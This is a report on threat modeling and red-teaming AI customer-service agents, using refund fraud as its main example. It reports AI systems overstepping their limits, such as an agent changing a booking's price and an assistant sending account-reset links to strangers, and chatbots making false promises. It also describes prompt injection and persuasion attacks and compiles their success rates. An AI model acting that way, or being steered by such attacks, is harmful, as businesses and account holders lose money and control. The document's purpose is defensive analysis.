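Until recently, teams listed frauds largely from memory, but a public catalog of fraud techniques now exists. MITRE (2026) released the Fight Fraud Framework (F3) on April 9, 2026. It is free, and MITRE built it from members' real-world data. Help Net Security's *MITRE releases a shared fraud-cyber framework built from real attack data* lists its seven tactics as reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, defense evasion, positioning, execution and monetization. ATT&CK does not include monetization or positioning, which covers the preparations a fraudster makes after getting in. An earlier academic catalog, *FIST* (2025), has 93 techniques under nine tactics.

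When considering monetization, an analyst asks how a thief would turn an approved refund into money they can keep, a question that security analysts may skip. At the retailer, the thief would only have to name a new card. If refunds could go only to the card used for the order, a stolen account would be worth much less.

F3 may help less with customers who lie about their own orders. It is meant for financial institutions, and one of its design principles, according to MITRE (2026), is that an institution must be able to see a technique's effects during the incident. A false claim about a broken plate can leave the same records as an honest one, so the retailer will learn more about this kind of refund abuse from its own returns staff.

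### What happened when researchers applied three methods to one system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, from the Hamburg University of Technology and the company CREATUM, wanted to know how threat modeling methods designed for AI perform outside the papers that introduced them. In June 2025 they searched a research database, found 337 papers and narrowed them to eight. Only two methods met their selection criteria, so they relaxed the criteria to include a third.

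The AI-as-a-Service framework groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE-based threats for each group. Analysts using ADMIn look for attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI provides 72 additional symbols and uses databases including ATLAS.

The researchers applied all three to the company's email and reporting system, which had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The study counts three processes that use a language model, but analyzes four as supported by AI. The researchers then compared the threats each method produced with OWASP's 2025 list:

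| OWASP's 2025 category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI | Rank in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found | 2 |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found | 5 |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed | 10 |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed | 3 |
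| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed | 8, as hidden context exposure |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 9 |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed | 7 |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found | 6 |

All three methods missed five of the nine categories that applied. They did best on attacks against the model and its data, and worst on what happens after the model produces an output. This is worrying for the refund desk, where the $900 payment falls under excessive agency, refund software that accepts any amount falls under improper output handling, and a false promise to a customer falls under misinformation.

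The AI-as-a-Service framework's failure to find prompt injection may be partly a matter of terminology. The framework includes evasion, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe as manipulating outside inputs to change the model's behavior or bypass the intended processing. That is close to a definition of prompt injection. The researchers sensibly assigned a threat to an OWASP category only when the match was clear, but a more generous reader might have credited the framework with covering prompt injection.

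Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods on seven measures, using a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven. Every method did worst on threats that involve both people and technology. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". In their answers on adoption, developers asked for templates, short training sessions and a connection to the tickets they use to track their work. The developers had not used the methods but had read a summary that included the coverage results, so their ratings are not independent evidence that ThreatFinderAI finds more threats.

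The study also tested the methods on only one system, so it can't show how they would perform on others. This system writes reports and apparently cannot make payments, so there was less excessive agency to find than in a system that issues refunds. But a method that missed excessive agency here might also miss it when money is involved. The study had no comparison group that used plain STRIDE or no method, so it cannot show whether the AI-specific methods were an improvement.

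Scoring the methods against OWASP's list creates other problems. Every category counts equally, so a method that finds unbounded consumption but misses the $900 refund scores as well as one that does the reverse. An analyst who copied the list would get a perfect score. ThreatFinderAI draws on another OWASP project, which could give it an advantage. The comparison doesn't penalize false alarms, and it gives no clear credit for predicting that customers will lie. OWASP has since replaced the 2025 edition, but this changes the result little because the categories are nearly the same. The main difference is that excessive agency, which all three methods missed, is now third.

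### Choosing a combination

No published trial compares combinations of these frameworks, so companies have to choose based on how much work each involves and which questions it adds. Any company should begin with the table of flows and permissions, because a list of threats is hard to apply to a system that nobody has described.

A small shop probably rents its chatbot and has no security staff. It can go through PHANTOM-B in an afternoon and write a few misuse cases with whoever handles returns. It should also ask the supplier the three questions about excessive agency: which functions the chatbot has, which records they can change and which actions happen without approval. If the chatbot can only answer questions, the shop can spend most of its time on the risk of the chatbot making false promises. ATLAS, PASTA and MAESTRO would probably take more time than they save.

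The hypothetical retailer has more at stake because its model issues refunds. It should add the 54 STRIDE checks and a fraud risk assessment with the finance department, which would cover the risks from the unchecked card and the employee who edits the policy.

A bank usually already has a fraud risk assessment and should add the model to it rather than start a separate AI document. F3 suits a bank better than a retailer. STRIDE can cover the technical parts, and attack trees are worth the effort for the few largest losses. If the bank's security team uses ATT&CK, it can learn ATLAS fairly easily and begin with the realized techniques. STPA is useful for decisions that can also harm an honest customer, such as freezing an account.

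A platform with millions of accounts and many agents has the strongest case for the demanding methods. It should apply STRIDE to every component that acts on a model's request, use both OWASP lists, and follow ATLAS for new attack techniques. MAESTRO is worth adding once agents delegate work to other agents. For account recovery, the platform should also use STPA, because it makes the team write down which component is supposed to refuse a stranger and how anyone would know if it stopped doing so.

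## Would the frameworks have found the failures?

Without a trial comparing the frameworks, the best available check is to apply them to past failures. Five cases cover much of what can go wrong at a refund desk: Instagram's recovery assistant, the price change in Tenable's test, Air Canada's wrong answer about bereavement fares, the UK shop's 80% discount, and refund claims with fake photographs. OWASP's lists and a fraud risk assessment would together identify all five failures, while STRIDE doesn't help with three of them. This comparison makes the newer lists look better than they are, and several of the scores are debatable.

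### The scoring rule

An analyst who writes "attackers may abuse the chatbot" has not found anything that a team could fix. To earn credit, a framework has to lead to the specific fault, and there are three possible scores:

- Names: the framework's text describes this kind of fault in an entry, a question or an example.
- Reaches: one of the framework's questions leads to the fault, but only if the analyst has drawn or listed the right element.
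- No prompt: the analyst would have to think of the fault unaided.

STRIDE's six terms keep their ordinary meanings here. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) adapts each one to language models, which is reasonable, but with enough adaptation the six terms could cover almost anything. Catch-all entries don't count as finding a failure either. This excludes PHANTOM-B's "missing security engineering", which Shostack describes as a catch-all and which would otherwise cover nearly every fault in the grid.

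### The grid

| Fault to find | STRIDE | PHANTOM-B | OWASP's lists | STPA | Fraud risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram: software sent reset links to addresses that did not match the account | Reaches, through spoofing, if password reset is a separate process | Reaches, through the question of what the model controls | Names, under excessive agency | Reaches, if the team lists sending a link as an action | Reaches, if the team counts losses to users |
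| Tenable: the function for editing a reservation could change its price | Reaches, through tampering, if the analyst lists the fields | Reaches, through the question of what the model controls | Names, under excessive agency | Reaches, if the team lists changing the price as an action | Reaches, if the team looks for what prevents a false price |
| Air Canada: the chatbot described a refund that the airline did not offer | No prompt | Names, under hallucination | Names, under misinformation | Reaches, if the team lists answers as actions | No prompt |
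| UK discount: the chatbot promised a discount that nobody had approved | No prompt | Names, under prompt injection and hallucination | Names, under misinformation | Reaches, if the team lists offers as actions | Reaches, if the team knows the chatbot can make offers |
| Fake photographs: a refund process accepts a generated picture as proof of damage | No prompt | Reaches, through the question of what the model decides | No prompt | Reaches, through the controller's false picture of the situation | Names, as a false claim |

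STPA has no list of faults, but a team using it can find all five. This depends on how the team lists the system's actions. A team that listed the travel agent's actions as its designers intended them would write "change the dates" and "change the number of guests", and would never consider the price.

OWASP's lists name four faults, but they have 20 entries in total, compared with six in STRIDE. A longer list has more chances to match, and the grid leaves out the time a team spends on entries that turn out to be irrelevant.

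The newer frameworks also have the advantage of being written after some of the failures. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* cites the Air Canada case as an example, so it was bound to cover it. Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, before OWASP had a list for language models. STRIDE, STPA and fraud risk assessment all existed by then, and only STPA finds the fault. PHANTOM-B came out in July 2026, after all the cases in the grid. OWASP's success with the Instagram case is more meaningful, because its 2025 list already included excessive agency when Meta released the assistant in March 2026.

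### The contested cells

Excessive agency usually means that a model can do more than it needs to. A recovery assistant needs to request reset links, so on a narrow reading Instagram's assistant did not have excessive agency. The entry gets credit because of its advice on complete mediation, the principle that software should check every request. OWASP tells developers to make the systems that carry out a model's requests check authorization, and not to let the model decide what it may do. By Meta's account, the reset software failed to make that check.

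A team that followed the repudiation prompt would have started keeping records of the Air Canada chatbot's conversations, but the chatbot would have kept giving the wrong answer. Repudiation might seem to fit the case because Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot said.

Fake photographs are harder to score under STRIDE. A customer who edits a genuine receipt has tampered with it, and one who falsely denies receiving a parcel has repudiated the delivery. A customer who generates a picture of a broken plate has done neither, because there was no genuine picture to alter. All three want an undeserved refund, but whether STRIDE covers the fraud depends on how they lie. "No prompt" seems a fair score for the generated photograph, though an analyst who defines tampering more broadly would disagree.

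Two entries in OWASP's 2026 list come close to covering fake photographs. According to Invicti, the prompt injection entry now includes instructions hidden in images, and the misinformation entry includes wrong answers that lead to wrong actions. But a generated picture of a crack needs no hidden instructions, and a model that sees a crack in it has read the picture correctly. A team could test the model on a thousand genuine photographs and get excellent results without learning how it handles fakes.

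PHANTOM-B counts as covering the UK discount partly because Shostack uses "prompt injection" broadly. His example of the grandmother who approved out-of-policy expenses contains no command to the model and is closer to persuasion. Under a narrower definition, the hallucination entry would still cover the discount, because the shop's chatbot made up a coupon code.

The fraud assessment's score for Instagram depends on whose losses the team counts. The thieves took accounts from users but no money directly from Meta, so a team that assessed only fraud against the company could have left out account recovery.

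### Instagram, with and without a separate reset process

Suppose an analyst draws Instagram's recovery service as a user, a single process called "support assistant" and a store of account records. The spoofing check applies to the user, so the analyst considers whether a stranger could pose as an account's owner. The analyst would probably reason that the assistant sends the reset link to the owner's email address, where a stranger can't read it, and move on believing the service is safe from spoofing.

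Suppose the analyst draws password reset as its own process. The assistant passes it a username and an email address, both supplied by someone Meta has not identified. To check this process for spoofing, the analyst has to establish how the reset software verifies that the address belongs to the account. It can do so only by comparing the address with the account records, so the diagram needs an arrow from those records to the reset process. If nobody can say which code makes the comparison, the analyst has found the fault without needing any knowledge of language models.

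Even so, drawing the right diagram might not have prevented the thefts. Meta wrote that the software "did not properly verify" the address, and promised to fix the check at the Instagram recovery entry point. The wording suggests that the design included a check that failed on one route into the software, although Meta's letter is not detailed enough to be sure. If so, a careful team could have listed the threat, recorded the check as its response, and considered the threat handled.

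To catch the bug, somebody had to request a reset with a stranger's address and see whether the software refused. The team would need to repeat this test whenever it connected something new to the reset software, such as a support assistant. The test is part of answering Shostack's question "Did we do a good job?" Meta therefore appears to have either applied an old method badly or not followed it through to a test.

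### The UK discount, letter by letter

The shop's owner never intended the chatbot to handle money. According to dev.ua, the owner wrote that it was supposed to answer questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., and that it had worked well for more than six months. Then a customer got it to demonstrate percentage calculations, moved on to discounts on a hypothetical order, and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot first produced a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%.

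Most of STRIDE doesn't apply. As far as the owner's post shows, the customer didn't use a false identity. No record changed, because the coupon code never existed in the shop's system. Nobody leaked data or blocked the service, and the owner didn't deny what the chatbot had written.

The remaining STRIDE category is elevation of privilege. The owner has the power to set prices, so a customer who can talk a chatbot into a binding discount has in effect gained that power. Hinojosa's view that a business should stand behind what its chatbot promises would give this argument some support. If a promise counts as a privilege, STRIDE covers the failure.

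This has two problems. First, the reply carrying the promise is a data flow, and analysts don't usually check data flows for elevation of privilege. Second, they would check the chatbot itself, but only for functions that a customer could misuse, and this chatbot apparently had no function for creating discounts. The shop's ordering system even rejected the code.

"Privilege" would also become too broad to be useful. Air Canada's chatbot would have elevated Moffatt's privileges just by answering a question about refunds. An analyst who had already marked promises as decision points would easily find the UK failure without STRIDE. The word "privilege" would not help anyone else see that a sentence could cost the shop thousands of pounds.

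The other methods share a weakness in that they also rely on the owner's description of the chatbot. The owner would presumably have said that it answered questions, so STPA and a fraud risk assessment would have started from a list of actions that didn't include discounts. The team has to add "make an offer" to the list even when nobody designed the chatbot to make one. PHANTOM-B probably has the best chance of finding this failure, since its question about what happens if hallucinations are worse than expected makes sense to a shop owner with no security training.

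### Where published mappings disagree

Most of the published attempts to match these cases with a framework concern Instagram. According to Claw Times, OWASP's review of incidents from early 2026 matched eight incidents with entries on both OWASP lists, but it covered only events up to April 11, six days before the thefts began.

In *When the AI Becomes the Attacker*, the security blogger cyberwarrior76 names excessive agency as the root cause, as the grid does, and cites identity and privilege abuse from OWASP's list for agents. The blogger also blames prompt injection, which Willison thought hardly applied. The grid does not count prompt injection for this case because the attacker in the video made a plain request.

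HEAL Security relays a different diagnosis, that the assistant was a "confused deputy", a program induced to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy first documented this problem in 1988. It is a form of privilege escalation, so the matching STRIDE threat would be elevation of privilege instead of spoofing. Either threat leads the analyst to the missing comparison of addresses, so the score would stay the same.

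HEAL Security's account describes an assistant with no deterministic authentication check, whereas Meta describes verification that did not work properly. The difference affects whether threat modeling could have found the failure, because an analyst can see a missing check on a diagram but needs a test to find a broken one.

Security vendors also disagree about the case. Check Point's *The Meta AI Account Recovery Incident Wasn't Just a Chatbot Problem* attributes the incident to a lack of independent verification, and PointGuard AI's *Meta Support Chatbot Hands Over Instagram Accounts* calls it an authorization failure around an AI interface. Both explanations fit the grid. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* states that the attackers exploited no software vulnerability, which contradicts Meta's letter. A team that accepted this version would have little reason to examine the reset software.

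Tenable calls its own price change a prompt injection, whereas it falls under excessive agency in the grid. But Tenable's advice supports the grid's classification, because it is a remedy for excessive permissions. Tenable tells companies to limit an agent's write access to specific fields, even if they have to restructure or split their data stores.

### How far to trust the scores

Anyone who fills in such a grid already knows what the failures were. This probably inflates the "reaches" scores most, because an analyst who knows about the Instagram bug knows exactly which process to draw separately. In April 2026, password reset would have been one of many things the assistant could do, and a team might reasonably have spent its time on another.

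Researchers have ways to reduce this problem. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) uses a catalog based on MAESTRO and a tool that automates STRIDE to compare the threats facing a payment protocol for AI agents. The tool's input left out the catalog's terminology, its examples and the number of threats the tool was expected to find. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) checks the output of two tools against applications with known vulnerabilities. Nobody has applied either procedure to the five cases.

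Five cases is also a very small sample, and it includes only failures that attracted publicity. A stolen White House account or a free vacation makes the news, but a $60 refund for an unbroken plate doesn't, even if it happens a hundred times a month. The grid is therefore weak evidence of how much each framework would save a typical company.

There is also no public record of what threat modeling, if any, Meta, Air Canada or the UK shop did. Meta may have used STRIDE and missed the fault, found it and fixed it badly, or never held a session. Tenable built its agent to demonstrate an attack, so its failure is not evidence of how a real travel company would have prepared.

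STRIDE's low score depends on some borderline classifications. If a promise counts as a privilege and a fake photograph counts as tampering, STRIDE covers at least four of the five faults instead of two. The scores for Instagram and Tenable's agent depend less on definitions, because both faults let someone change something that the software should have protected.

### Whether existing methods suffice

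One view is that sound use of existing methods would have prevented most of the losses. This is persuasive when measured by known losses, because the Instagram thefts affected thousands of accounts, whereas the Air Canada, UK discount and dead-crab cases each concerned a single customer. STRIDE covers the Instagram fault, and a simple test would have exposed it.

Much current advice on language models also amounts to older security engineering, such as complete mediation, which predates language models by decades. The 2026 OWASP list, as quoted by Invicti, tells developers to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, similarly recommends enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do in an announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026).

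Even the Air Canada case did not need a new kind of analysis. The lawyer Barry Sookman, commenting on the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, pointed to earlier cases about programmed computers with the same result. A lawyer reviewing the chatbot before launch could probably have foreseen the dispute, but STRIDE would not have prompted the security team to consult one.

However, known losses leave out the false claims that nobody detected. If 2% of the 10,000 claims the invented retailer's model decides each month were false and the model approved them all, the retailer would lose about $12,000 a month without a reportable incident.

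The objection is that methods built around unauthorized access don't cover persuasion by an authorized customer. A customer who uses their own account to falsely claim that a plate is broken needs no additional access. This lie doesn't fit well into STRIDE or OWASP's lists, so the objection is right about the methods a security team is most likely to use.

These cases give less support to a broader version of the objection. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that STRIDE, PASTA and OWASP's list do not cover an agent's reasoning and cannot follow a threat through its memory, planning and use of tools. None of the five faults depended on an agent's long-term memory or on a complicated plan. An attack that planted a false account note in one chat and used it in another would test that argument better.

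Fraud risk assessment, by contrast, was never built around unauthorized access. Retailers dealt with lying customers long before they had chatbots, and their fraud teams would quickly think of a faked photograph. Persuasion is therefore more a gap in software security methods than in established methods as a whole. A company that competently applied both STRIDE and a fraud risk assessment would have been led to consider every fault in the grid except Air Canada's, which PHANTOM-B or OWASP's misinformation entry would cover. In many companies the security and fraud teams work separately, so the harder task may be getting both to review the same diagram.

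The case for existing methods is weaker on prevention, because identifying a threat is not always enough to stop it. Better software checks would have stopped the Instagram thefts and Tenable's free trip. A fraud team can identify fake photographs as a threat just as confidently, but the retailer has no record of whether the plate was broken. It would have to decide how many false claims it can afford, and experience with human clerks is a poor guide to how often a model will approve them.

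## Estimating how often the model will be deceived and what that costs

The retailer needs some idea of how often its model will approve a false claim, and how many people will try one, to decide how many it can afford. A language model may deny a refund request and later approve the same request, so an analyst has to estimate a success rate, the share of attempts that get the attacker what they wanted under stated conditions.

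### Repeated tries and shared methods

Suppose each try has the same chance p of succeeding, whatever happened before. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A fraudster who makes five tries at 10% each has a 41% chance of getting a $100 refund. If 100 fraudsters do this and each stops after a success, about 41 of them get the refund, for a total loss of about $4,100.

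Suppose someone finds a method that works 90% of the time and posts it online. If it reaches 2,000 people who each try it once, 1,800 succeed and take $180,000 in total. That is 30% of the value of all the requests the model decides in a normal month.

Persistence alone couldn't cause a loss of that size. If the original 100 fraudsters all kept going until they got one refund each, they would take only $10,000. The analyst should therefore estimate each threat twice, once for people working separately and once for a method that has spread. Here is the calculation for two threats at the refund desk, with invented inputs:

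| Threat | People | Tries each | Chance per try | Loss per success | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claim within the limit, separate fraudsters | 100 | 5 | 10% | $100 | $4,100 |
| False claim within the limit, shared method | 2,000 | 1 | 90% | $100 | $180,000 |
| $900 refund through the missing check, separate fraudsters | 10 | 5 | 2% | $900 | $865 |
| $900 refund through the missing check, shared method | 2,000 | 1 | 90% | $900 | $1,620,000 |

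The $900 refund is the retailer's most obvious weakness, but with these inputs it costs less in an ordinary month than small false claims do. It becomes by far the largest threat if a method for obtaining it spreads. Somebody would probably notice long before the loss reached $1.6 million, so the actual loss depends heavily on how fast the retailer reacts.

To combine the two estimates, the analyst needs the chance that a method will spread in a given month. For false claims, a shared method adds more to the expected loss than separate fraudsters do once that chance exceeds about 2.3% ($4,100 divided by $180,000). There doesn't seem to be good public data on how often methods spread, but the Instagram thefts suggest that the chance isn't negligible, since people traded that method on Telegram.

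### Why real tries are not independent

Repeating the same kind of attack often achieves less than the formula predicts, because some requests are much harder than others. Nakash and colleagues tried each of 20 forbidden airline requests four times on a GPT-4o agent, and 70% of the tries succeeded. If every try had an independent 70% chance, 99% of the requests should have succeeded at least once. Only 85% did, because three requests failed all four times.

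Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show the same pattern over many more attempts. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated software through its screen without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the cumulative success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the cumulative rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth.

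Earlier messages in a conversation also change the odds, sometimes in the attacker's favor. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, August 2026) tested whether a model that has refused a large request becomes more likely to grant a smaller one. Claude Opus 5 granted the smaller request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one. The rate fell from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test used 60 requests with fixed wording and ran each ten times per condition.

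Those requests asked for opinions about types of institutions, though. When Jordan tried the technique on requests the models had refused in public benchmarks, it didn't significantly help with any model. The benchmark requests mostly asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. A refund may be more like that than like an opinion, so the retailer shouldn't assume that asking for $900 first makes $90 easier to get.

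Hashemi Rad and colleagues found more direct evidence in a simulated shop. Their simulated customers completed an honest request before starting an unrelated attack in the same conversation, and the average failure rate of six models rose from 39% to 56%. Conversation length doesn't seem to explain the increase, because two models did better in attacks of similar length without the honest request. Sending the policy again before the attack didn't help the two models the researchers tried it on.

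Attackers who reuse successful attacks cause the largest departure from independence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models with hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding. But when the organizers reran a selection of successful attacks on the models they had originally worked on, the attacks succeeded at least half the time against the Claude and GPT models.

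A success rate of 0.5% therefore applies to attackers who are still searching for a method, and the rate for someone who copies a working method can be a hundred times higher. One participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. For several models, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes became more frequent partway through the competition, possibly because participants had found a strategy and begun to reuse it.

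This makes the 90% in the refund example pessimistic but not absurd. At 50%, the 2,000 people would take $100,000. When Yao and colleagues followed up with made-up facts, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reversed 85.4% of its denials, though only with reasoning switched off.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Tests of agents that must follow a company's policy most closely resemble the refund desk. In these tests, a language model usually plays the dishonest customer and adapts to the agent's replies.

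The failure rate depends heavily on what the customer wants. The same GPT-4o agent that failed in 70% of tries at the airline failed in 2.5% at a shop, where Nakash and colleagues tested whether it would skip a required identity check. At the airline, the attacker could invent facts, such as having bought insurance, that made a forbidden cancellation look allowed. A false story about a broken plate seems closer to the airline cases. The airline attacker also knew the full policy, which real customers may not.

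The attacker's skill matters too. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 28% of the basic attacks by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, but in only 12% when the simulated customer had the same goal and facts but no prepared story or tactics. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the figures were 36% and 22%. A success rate therefore applies only to the attacker and agent tested, and a retailer that tests with unimaginative attackers will underestimate how often its agent can be deceived.

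*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested banking agents on 107 scenarios and found that four models failed in 35.5% to 50.5% of them. In the category most like refund abuse, disputes and reimbursement claims that the account records contradicted, the agents handled only 16 of 36 attempts safely. Gemini 3.6 Flash's share of safe outcomes fell from 64.5% to 51.0% when it had to search the bank's 698 policy documents for the relevant rule instead of receiving it. A test that gives the model the right page may therefore overstate how well the whole process works. Pai and Xian call their results preliminary because they ran each scenario once and a language model graded only the transcripts.

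Studies of persuasion techniques are larger but less relevant. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports on 126,000 conversations that asked three reasoning models for help making regulated drugs. The models complied with 51.3% of prompts that used one of seven classic principles of persuasion, such as authority or commitment, and with 35.3% of control prompts of similar length and tone. The drugs were chosen because the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, so the effect is probably larger than it would be for an arbitrary request.

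This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that arguments and emotional appeals had little effect when they added no new facts. The difference may be that their models were checking a claim against written criteria, where persuasion can't replace missing evidence such as a receipt. The refund desk's task is much more like that test than like handling a request for drug recipes.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and caused over 62,000 policy violations, or roughly 3% of attempts. But on a benchmark subset, a single query broke 20% to 60% of the targeted rules, and ten queries broke nearly all of them for most models. These percentages are higher partly because they measure the share of rules broken at least once, rather than the share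 of attempts that succeeded.

Competitions also test defenses that look perfect. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have easily bypassed defenses with a reported attack success rate of 0%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes one such competition, which offered a first prize of $8,000 for attacks on ten models and five defenses.

Developers publish prompt injection success rates in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. VentureBeat reported that 31.5% of attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. These safeguards may do much less for the refund desk, where a customer can lie without hiding any instructions. Newer models seem to be improving, as Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside injection benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6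 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 did well against attacks typed into the chat but worse against those that arrived through tools and outside content.

System cards are hard to compare. Some give the share of attempts that worked, while others give the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a robustness score, where higher is better, and covered only known attacks on one part of the product.

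| Source | Models and date of publication | Tries | Did attackers adapt? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nakash and colleagues | GPT-4o, June 2025 | 4 per request; 20 airline and 30 retail requests | During a conversation, not between tries | Airline: 70% per try, 85% within four. Retail: 2.5% and 6.7% |
| Hashemi Rad and colleagues | Six models, November 2026 | 1 per task; 153 basic tasks, 353 after an honest request | During a conversation | 28% to 48% failed; 42% to 66% after an honest request |
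| Pai and Xian | Four models, August 2026 | 1 per scenario; 107 scenarios | During a conversation | 35.5% to 50.5% failed |
| Meincke and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, May 2026 | 500 per combination of model, drug, principle and prompt type | No | Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 22 models, July 2025 | About 1.8 million | Yes, human participants | Over 62,000 violations |
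| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, March 2026 | About 272,000 | Between attempts | 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt |
| VentureBeat, on Anthropic's system card | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Up to 200 | Not stated | 17.8% on one try; by the 200th, 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them |
| VentureBeat, on Anthropic's system card | Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 129 browser environments | Not stated | 31.5% per attempt without safeguards, 0.5% with them |

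The retailer can't just pick a rate from this table. The rates for a single try range from under 1% to 70%, most of the models were no longer the best available by December 2026, and none of the researchers tested with the retailer's policy, records or software. The figures are more useful as a warning against assuming a rate near zero without testing.

### Testing the refund desk

The retailer can test its process on a copy of the refund software with fictitious orders. Suppose its returns staff write 60 false claims based on ones they have seen, and a tester runs each claim five times, for a total of 300 conversations.

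The tester should score each attempt by what the refund software paid, because the chat can be misleading. Pai and Xian warn that a grader who reads only the transcript may call a conversation safe when the agent took an unsafe action. In most scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of the harmful action, and thousands of attacks met the scenarios' requirements. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* compares five models on 100 attack scripts and finds airline support the easiest to exploit, but it is weaker evidence about payments because its models had no tools and its graders scored only the first reply.

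*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) instead counts the tool calls that agents made and the money they lost. For the retailer, the equivalent is an entry in the payment records. If the model promises a refund that the software rejects, the tester should record the promise separately, since the retailer may still have to honor it.

The tester also needs to separate fraud from poor service, since Hashemi Rad and colleagues count both in their failure rates. Nakash and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent did what the attacker wanted. The loss calculation should use a success rate defined this way.

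Honest customers belong in the test because an agent that refuses everyone has a perfect record against fraud. For each false claim, the staff should write a true one that resembles it as closely as possible, such as a real crack in the same plate with a genuine photograph. Hashemi Rad and colleagues combine the two results in a measure they call paired selective trustworthiness:

PST = the average over all attacks of r × c

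Here r is 1 if the agent handled the attack safely and explicitly refused it, and 0 otherwise. c is the share of matching honest requests that the agent completed. An agent that refuses a false claim but pays only half of the matching true claims scores 0.5 on the false claim. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71% of the basic attacks but had a PST of 66%, because it also failed to complete some honest requests.

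A single score can hide which error costs more. In one *Argo-Bench* (2026) task, an agent must find couriers who share fraudulent refunds with their regular customers. Removing an honest courier costs about $384 in margin, while leaving a fraudulent partnership in place costs about $140 in refunds. On these figures alone, the company should remove a courier only if the chance of fraud is above 73% (384 / (384 + 140)). The retailer can do the same calculation for refusals once it estimates what it loses when an honest customer leaves.

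Using a language model to play the fraudster makes a test of this size affordable, but some models refuse the role. Pai and Xian therefore avoided heavily safety-trained models, because attacks that never happen make the agent look safer than it is. Hashemi Rad and colleagues had to discard conversations in which the simulated customer would not play its part. The retailer should check that each fake customer actually made the false claim, and count the conversations it discards.

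The company should also let a few testers attack the process however they like for a day, reward them for each refund they obtain, and record every failed attempt. They can change their stories after a refusal, as real fraudsters would. A tester who succeeds should repeat the method at least 20 or 30 times with different orders and accounts, to estimate roughly how often it would work for people who copy it.

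### How many trials are enough

If the 300 conversations produce no wrongful refund, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the test can't rule out 1% at the usual 95% confidence. More generally, after n independent trials with no success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the retailer would need about 3,000 trials with no success.

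However, five runs of the same claim are not five independent trials. If the model always treats a given claim the same way, the 300 conversations amount to only 60 independent trials, and the rate could be as high as about 5%. The true bound is probably between 1% and 5%. Testing new claims therefore improves the estimate more than repeating old ones. Jordan similarly found that precision depended on the number of different requests, not on how often each one ran. The 153 basic tasks of Hashemi Rad and colleagues likewise repeat 17 scenarios, each with nine sets of names and orders.

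Repeated runs are still useful for finding claims that work only occasionally. Nakash and colleagues estimate the chance of at least one success in k tries from n actual runs, c of which succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If one of the retailer's five runs of a claim succeeds, pass@2 is 1 − C(4, 2)/C(5, 2) = 1 − 6/10, or 40%. The tester calculates this for each claim and averages the results, which avoids treating easy and hard claims as if they had the same success rate.

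Even a large test covers only the attacks that someone thought of. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. A team that made 300 attempts of the same quality would have had about a 22% chance of seeing none succeed, yet participants eventually broke the model in 13 of 37 scenarios.

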